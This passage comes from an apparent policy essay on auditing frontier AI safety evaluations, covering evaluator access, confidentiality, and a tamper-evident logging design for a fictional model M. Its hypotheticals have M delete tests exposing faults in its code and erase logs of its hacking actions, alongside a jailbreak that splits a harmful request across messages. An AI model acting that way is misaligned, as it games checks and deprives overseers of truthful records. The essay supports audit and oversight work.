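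METR called a report "far from adequate", which is evidence that it doesn't just say what Anthropic wants to hear. But the objection about authority is correct, because Anthropic chose METR, set the terms and can end the arrangement. A law that requires audits, as Illinois's will from 2028, would make it harder for a developer to drop an auditor after a bad review.

### Time and access before a release

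Most outside evaluators get far less access than METR now has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually lack time to design new tests, build suitable tools for the model or repeat runs that failed. A longer evaluation causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators may end up testing a version that is never released. If the developer published a hash of the tested version, others could at least detect the difference.

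Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators enter requests and read the outputs | Brief assertions about the results | A minor update |
| AL2 | They also see some internal signals and can train the model further on their own data | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | A significant jump in ability |
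| AL3 | They have full access to the model's internal workings | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Assertions at AL1 can be very brief. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. If the developer of the invented model M gave a similar assurance after running its 200 hacking tasks five times, the evaluator would not learn that there had been five runs. At AL3, the evaluator could read the report on each run if the developer handed over every report.

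*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels for grading the strength of an audit as a whole. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. At higher levels, auditors can take less of the company's information on trust and need more unpublished evidence and more ways to test what the company says.

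An AAL-1 audit of M might use the test results, a selection of transcripts and interviews with the people who ran the tests. An AAL-4 audit would need a continuous record of M's tests and a way to detect runs the developer kept out of it. METR's October review was short and based on one document, which puts it near the bottom of such a scale. The six staff with employee-like access can gather stronger evidence, but they still rely on Anthropic's systems for a complete record.

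### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators without direct access get much of their information from a company's employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

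The three fired researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

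The public can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly right, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the company has forbidden. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, other employees now have a reason to tell METR less when they are unsure of the rules. An auditor can't measure this effect, because there is no record of the messages employees decide not to send.

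Whistleblower laws would help only in some cases. The protections in California's SB 53 do not cover reports to outside evaluators, and an employee who answers METR's routine questions is usually not reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the law. California could extend these protections to employees who report to approved evaluators or answer their questions. It would then need to define what employees may share and through which channel, since OpenAI says the dispute is about the handling of information. Even then, a fired employee might need months to prove that the law applied.

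Employees take less of a risk if auditors can search the records themselves. An auditor with access to the issue tracker could find the engineer's note that M deleted a test, so no employee would have to decide whether to send it. The developer could log what the auditor opened, which would help resolve later disputes about sensitive information. But the auditor could not find doubts that nobody had written down. OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, and an auditor might have learned that only by interviewing them. Employees would still need protection for what they said in such interviews.

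### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers' commercial secrets are often the same facts that an assessor most needs. The best evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's research is likely to include details of how it does that research. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason if rivals would use the information to build dangerous models sooner or with less care. Unlike publication, redaction can be reversed later if the caution proves unnecessary.

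Publishing details of safeguards can also weaken them. An account of what Anthropic's monitoring misses would help an attacker avoid detection, and later models might learn to do the same if the account entered their training data. Some transcripts are dangerous in themselves. Charnock and colleagues note that they might reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards, and a developer may be unable to prove how serious a finding is without showing the dangerous part.

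Some of these concerns apply to auditors as well as to the public. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to work out details of its design. An evaluator given a version without safeguards could misuse it. Staff who assess several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so anyone who broke into METR's systems might learn about four rivals at once.

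In March 2026, hackers stole a METR access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, hackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a part that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

Confidentiality can also improve the evidence. Employees may write more frankly about a model's faults if they know that competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers won't read every draft. A company that expected everything to be published might investigate less, or write down less of what it found. A company may also show an auditor its most sensitive records only if it can control what the auditor publishes.

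These reasons justify restricting who reads the records, but not destroying the records or hiding them from every auditor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce the risks with measures such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of what evaluators open. Enclaves can also limit what an auditor takes away.

The harder problem is that the developer decides what to redact, and it has an interest in hiding embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones. METR's statements about redactions help readers judge how much to trust each report. In its report on the four companies, METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing it had left out was important to its conclusions. In its November report, it warned that most of its best evidence was missing.

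Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a trusted auditor is not enough and that other experts need to see the evidence and debate it. She considers the science of how people might lose control of AI too young for auditors simply to verify companies' claims. Companies rarely make claims precise enough to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger.

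METR's experience in November supports her. It found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to read it. Developers could publish more of this evidence without giving away secrets. For the examples missing from its August report, Anthropic could give the number of cases, their dates and how serious each was. Rivals and attackers would learn little, but readers could see whether the missing evidence was mostly bad news.

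## A worked record for one model release

Outsiders can check the facts behind a safety report only if the developer decides, before the first test, what to record. METR could not do this in its October review. In this example, the developer of a fictional model, M, plans its tests in March 2027 and releases M in April, and auditors examine the record four years later. The dates, scores and people are also fictional, but most of the record's fields come from published schemes.

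Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards that cover the context of a test, such as who ran it and what access they had. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields that the testing tool Inspect saves for each run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hash-chained log that holds human decisions, such as approvals, alongside technical events.

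### Filing the plan

On 1 March the developer files plans for 40 evaluations with a registrar, an outside body that publishes the existence and date of each plan and keeps the contents confidential until release. The evaluations average 60 tasks each, and the developer will run each evaluation five times, so it expects 40 × 60 × 5 = 12,000 transcripts.

Under the plan, the developer will run the hacking evaluation five times, with 200 tasks in each run. If M completes an average of 40 or more tasks per run, the developer will add safeguards. The developer may discard a run only if the practice network breaks down, and must then repeat the run and report both. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before the test. Readers can check the timing against the date the plan was filed.

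The plan also states its assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend. One is that a model failing these tasks could not break into a real company's network. Auditors who read the plan in 2031 will know whether later events contradicted that assumption.

M is still in training on 1 March, so the plan can't include a hash of its final weights. In the plan, the developer states only that it will test the version it intends to release. Each test run starts by recording the hash of the weights being tested. On release day, the developer publishes the hash of the released version, and a reader who has both hashes can check whether they match.

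### Fields for an evaluation

| Field | Entry for the first hacking run | Similar field in |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters | McCaslin and colleagues (version, no hash) |
| Test version | Version 3 of the tasks; revision number of the test code | UK AISI |
| Settings | Tools, prompts, time and token limits; safeguards off | UK AISI; McCaslin and colleagues |
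| Attempts made | Run 1 of 5; two tasks retried after errors | UK AISI; McCaslin and colleagues |
| Scoring | 43 of 200; grading program and checks on it; any later corrections | UK AISI; McCaslin and colleagues |
| Transcripts | Numbers 1 to 200, with a commitment to each | UK AISI (no commitments) |
| Aborted runs | None (otherwise who stopped the run, when and why) | UK AISI (in part) |
| Testers | Four employees, three days, full access | Staufer and colleagues |
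| Expiry | Any change to the weights, system prompt or filters | Staufer and colleagues |

The first row adds the most to existing practice. Inspect records the model's name but not a hash of its weights, and one name can cover several versions, as it did with Llama 4 Maverick. The developer could put the hash in Inspect's free-form metadata field.

Some of the less obvious fields in Inspect's logs would help an auditor. One shows whether the test code had uncommitted changes, in which case the revision number isn't enough to rebuild the test. Another lists settings changed during a run, with who changed them, when and why. Cutting the time limit after 50 tasks, for instance, could lower M's score without leaving a trace in the plan. When somebody retries a failed run, Inspect creates a new log with the same task identifier and keeps the old one, so an auditor can connect the two.

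The expiry field shows readers when to stop relying on a result. None of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored had such a field.

### Fields for a red-team finding

| Field | Entry for the immobiliser trick |
|---|---|
| Method class | Harmful request split across several messages |
| Model and safeguards | Hashes as above; all filters on |
| Effort | 12 hours; 35 other methods failed |
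| Result | Worked in 4 of 10 tries |
| Severity | Moderate: practical help with car theft |
| Fix | From 20 March, the filter reads the whole conversation |
| Retest | Worked in 0 of 60 tries, by a different tester |
| Dangerous details | In a sealed file with its own commitment |

The STREAM criteria are for benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of them to matter for red-teaming too, but warn that they are not sufficient for it. The effort field adapts the criterion on reporting how hard testers tried to get around the safeguards, for example in hours. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether a short list of findings meant that M was robust or that the contractor had done little testing.

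The number of tries in the retest matters more than it might seem. If a trick still works with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The fix would have helped, since the trick used to work about 40% of the time, but the trick could still work one time in four. Sixty failed attempts in a row lower the upper limit on its success rate to about 5%.

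### Fields for an anomaly

| Field | Entry for the deleted test |
|---|---|
| Observer | An engineer on the product team |
| Time | Seen on 12 March at 14:20, reported at 14:45 |
| Context | The engineer had asked M to speed up a program; link to the transcript and model version |
| Observation | M deleted a test that would have exposed a fault in its new code |
| Triage decision | A reviewer from another team repeated the request 100 times; M deleted the test 7 times; low severity |
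| Closed by, and why | The head of safety accepted the risk on 19 March, until 30 September, because the next version should fix it |

Ojewale and colleagues want an incident record to show when someone detected the problem, who triaged it, what evidence they used, what they decided and what they still had to do. The last row uses another of their ideas, the risk waiver, which requires anyone who departs from a normal control to give a reason and limit how long or how widely the exception applies. A status of "closed" alone could mean that the developer fixed the problem, thought it harmless or lost interest.

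The engineer also gets a receipt. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes a design for live AI systems in which software signs a receipt for each record, and whoever holds the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce that record. If M's developer deleted the report, the engineer could prove that it had existed.

The release also needs an entry. An executive approves it on 2 April, and the record links the approval to the test results, the open findings and any objections. Developers who follow McCaslin and colleagues would also publish how long the safety staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed about them.

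### Keeping the log

The developer puts a commitment to each transcript in an append-only log. It keeps a second log, the register, for plans, the start and end of each run, red-team findings, anomaly reports and approvals. It publishes the root of each log every midnight. Two witnesses, a university and a foreign regulator, countersign the roots after checking that nobody has changed the earlier entries.

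The developer will need at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, 448 bytes in total, to prove to the auditors that a given transcript was in this log of 12,000.

The nightly root doesn't protect the day's records until midnight. So before each run, the testing software sends the registrar the model's hash and the test's name, and it starts the test only after receiving a signed reply.

### Dropping three bad runs

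M's five hacking runs score 43, 37, 41, 45 and 38. The average is 40.8, so the plan requires extra safeguards, which would delay the release. A manager notices that the average would be 37.5 without the first, third and fourth runs.

| What the manager does | Is it caught? |
|---|---|
| Leaves the three runs out of the system card | Yes, by anyone who compares it with the plan and the register |
| Deletes their 600 transcripts in May | Yes, when auditors ask for the files behind the commitments |
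| Deletes each run before the midnight root | Yes, because the registrar already has the notice of its start |
| Declares the three runs invalid because of network faults | Only if an auditor reads the transcripts and rejects the reason |
| Runs the test in secret and logs only the results that suit | Not by the log |

Declaring the runs invalid is the hardest of these to judge, because the manager can do it openly. Inspect's command for excluding samples rewrites the file, which then no longer matches its commitment. But the manager can log the new file as a correction, with "network faults" as the reason, and every proof will verify. An auditor then has to check the runs that scored 37 and 38 for the same faults. If those runs had them too, the manager has applied the rule only to the runs with high scores.

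The secret version takes more work. The manager could run M many times on a machine without the logging software, pick the five lowest results, then notify the registrar of each "new" run and feed M's saved answers through the software as if M were producing them. An outside body that supplied fresh tasks after each notice would prevent this, and so would a suitable enclave. Without either, the auditors' best chance of detecting it is a record kept for another purpose, as with the badge logs at Boeing. For example, the developer's scheduling system may show that M ran for 90 hours in a week when the register accounts for only 20.

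### The audit in 2031

In March 2031 a customer complains that M quietly removed safety checks from a factory's software, and a regulator orders an audit. The auditors first confirm that both witnesses signed the last root of the test period. They then have to choose transcripts by a method that neither they nor the developer can influence.

They announce on 7 April that they will use the number that a public randomness service publishes at noon the next day. Such services regularly publish fresh numbers that nobody can predict. If the number is *v*, the position of the *i*th transcript in the sample is

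1 + (H(v ‖ i) mod 12,000)

where H is the hash read as an ordinary number and "mod 12,000" means the remainder after dividing by 12,000. A real hash has up to 78 digits. If the first were just 8,461,207, the remainder would be 1,207, and the auditors would ask for transcript 1,208. They skip repeats and continue until they have 300. Anyone can redo the calculation.

The developer fixed the position of every transcript in 2027, long before anyone knew *v*. If it had known *v* first, it could have put harmless transcripts at the positions the formula would select. The auditors also have to name the draw in advance, because otherwise they could try several numbers and keep the one that gave the result they wanted.

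For each of the 300 sampled transcripts, the developer hands over the file, the random value in its commitment and the inclusion proof. The proofs total about 134 kilobytes. If 1% of the 12,000 transcripts show a serious problem, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 5% for the five samples in the EU's Code of Practice.

A sample from the whole log can still miss a problem that is confined to one test. Suppose M deleted the log of its actions in 10 of the 1,000 hacking transcripts. The 300 samples would include about 25 hacking transcripts and have only a 22% chance of including at least one of the ten. The auditors therefore draw a second sample of 258 from the hacking transcripts alone, which has a 95% chance of including at least one.

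Some files may have gone missing in four years. The auditors should count a missing transcript as a bad one unless the developer can show how it was lost, because otherwise the developer could discard the worst ones without consequence. This rule also covers the case where the manager deleted 600 transcripts in May 2027, since the chance that a sample of 300 would avoid all of them is less than one in a million.

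The auditors follow up the customer's complaint by searching the register for reports of deleted tests. They find the engineer's report and 22 more. The head of safety had accepted the risk until 30 September 2027, but nobody reviewed the decision when it expired, and M stayed on sale until 2030. The auditors can establish this because the entry includes a name and an expiry date. They can't determine from the register whether M's tendency to delete tests caused the trouble at the factory. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

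### Cost and storage

At a megabyte each, 12,000 transcripts take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Long tasks need more, partly because each request to the model normally repeats the conversation so far. A simple log of a 100-turn task would therefore store 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages instead of 100. UK AISI reports that removing the repeats and improving compression made typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

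M's weights are likely to be the largest item, possibly several terabytes. The developer has to keep them if it wants to reproduce an anomaly years later, and it has to guard them against theft for as long as it keeps them.

The cryptography takes very little time. On an Apple M4 Pro chip, the prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* built and signed a hash tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. Installing a logger can also be quick. Ojewale and colleagues attach theirs to a common training program with a few lines of code, although the logger covers only part of their design.

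Most of the expense is staff time. If one person needs a day to write each plan, 40 plans take about two working months. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reporting burdens auditors who are already short of time, especially at small organisations. A developer could reduce the burden by having software fill in every field it can read from the run itself, leaving people to write the reasons.

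### Lawsuits

M's record shows that the head of safety knew M sometimes deleted tests and accepted it. Any lawyer suing the developer would quote this in court, so a company's lawyers may well advise staff to discuss such things by phone, which would keep them out of the written record.

The objection is strongest for anomaly reports, because an engineer can choose not to file one without leaving a visible gap in the record. It is weakest for transcripts, since software saves them whatever they contain. The report form can help a little by asking only what the observer saw, not for opinions about danger or blame. But someone still has to record why the developer accepted a risk, which is the entry a plaintiff would most want.

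A full record can also help the defence. The developer can prove that it changed its filter within days of the contractor's finding and retested it 60 times. Destroying records is risky, because US federal courts can tell a jury to presume that electronic files were unfavourable to a company that destroyed them to keep them from the other side. However, this rule applies only to records that exist and only once a lawsuit is foreseeable, so it doesn't encourage people to create records in the first place.

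A legislature could go further and bar plaintiffs from using an anomaly report as proof of fault, but still let them use the transcript it refers to. Aviation protects pilots' reports in a similar way. People harmed by M would lose some evidence, but under the present rules much of that evidence might never be written. The protection should cover only reports filed on time and in full, so that a company can't use it to protect a memo written after the damage.

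A developer might also send awkward findings through its lawyers and claim they are confidential legal advice. A rule on record-keeping should therefore require developers to enter the listed fields in the register, no matter who else receives them.

### Dangerous content and erasure

Some entries are too dangerous to show most readers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave hazardous details out of its public report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement about them. M's record makes this easier by keeping the contractor's exact messages in a sealed file. An auditor can read the finding, its severity and the retest without opening that file.

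Personal data causes a different problem, because people in the EU can often require a company to erase information about them, while an append-only log can't drop an entry. The solution is to keep the information itself out of the log. For each field of an anomaly report, the developer computes a separate commitment and then hashes them together:

entry = H(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ … ‖ cₙ)

If the engineer asks the developer to erase their name, the developer deletes the name and the random value that went with it, and keeps the commitment. The entry's hash stays the same, so every proof still works and auditors can still check the other fields.

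Deleting the random value makes this a real erasure. With a plain hash of a name or phone number, as with a plain hash of a test score, someone could guess the input and check the guess by hashing it. Without the random value, nobody can test a guess against the commitment. Lawyers may still dispute whether the remaining commitment counts as personal data, but it no longer helps anyone identify the engineer. The developer also has to find and delete the copies in its backups and in the auditors' files.

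A dishonest developer could use erasure to destroy evidence, so each erasure should have its own entry in the register, with the field erased, the legal reason and the name of a second person who confirmed that the text was personal. If the developer erased the description of what M did along with the engineer's name, the auditors would see that and could ask why.

Ojewale and colleagues advise developers to log metadata rather than raw text, and warn against using logs to watch staff. The advice about metadata is good for conversations with the public but suits M's tests less well, because most test prompts contain no personal information and an auditor who has only metadata can't tell whether a task was flawed.

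### Thousands of anomalies

Automatic monitoring produces far more reports than people do. Suppose M's tests lead to 3,000 reports, 100 from staff and 2,900 from software that flags events like deleted files. One reviewer spending 15 minutes on each report would need 750 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work.

The reviewer can read all 100 staff reports and let software sort the other 2,900 into, say, 150 groups of similar cases. After reading one report from each group, the reviewer closes or escalates the whole group. As a check, a second person reads 300 of the 2,900 in full, chosen with a public random number so that the reviewer can't predict which. If the reviewer wrongly closed 29 of the 2,900, this check has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The two people read at most 550 reports between them, which takes about 138 hours.

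Closing reports in groups is also the easiest way to hide one, so the register should list every report in a group, the rule used to place it there, and the person who closed it. An AI model can do much of the sorting, as when Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The developer should avoid using M for this, since a model that hides its misbehaviour might also misfile the reports about it.

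### Entries lost before they are saved

A program can report that it has saved an entry while the entry is still in the computer's temporary memory, where a crash will erase it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measures how much preventing this slows the system. With four tasks running in parallel, signing a record and passing it to the operating system typically took 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting until the disk confirmed it had stored the record took 16 milliseconds, and capacity fell from about 27,000 records a second to about 240.

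Saving only 240 entries a second would be a serious drawback for a popular chatbot, but it hardly matters for tests. If each of the 12,000 transcripts has 100 steps and the software saves every step separately, there are 1.2 million entries. Saving them all takes about 83 minutes, spread over weeks of testing.

Inspect can hold several finished samples in a buffer before it writes them to the log. After a crash, its recovery command rebuilds the log from the samples already written and a separate database on the same computer. By default it marks the unfinished samples as cancelled so that someone can run them again. This recovery is convenient for honest testers, but it doesn't help if the disk fails or M damages the database during a hacking task. The developer should send each entry to a second machine, out of M's reach, before M takes its next step.

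Restoring a backup can also remove entries. If the developer restores Tuesday's copy of the log on Thursday, Wednesday's entries disappear and the restored log still passes all its internal checks. The prototype is not designed to detect this kind of attack. In M's case the two witnesses would notice, because they signed Wednesday's root and the restored log can't reproduce it.
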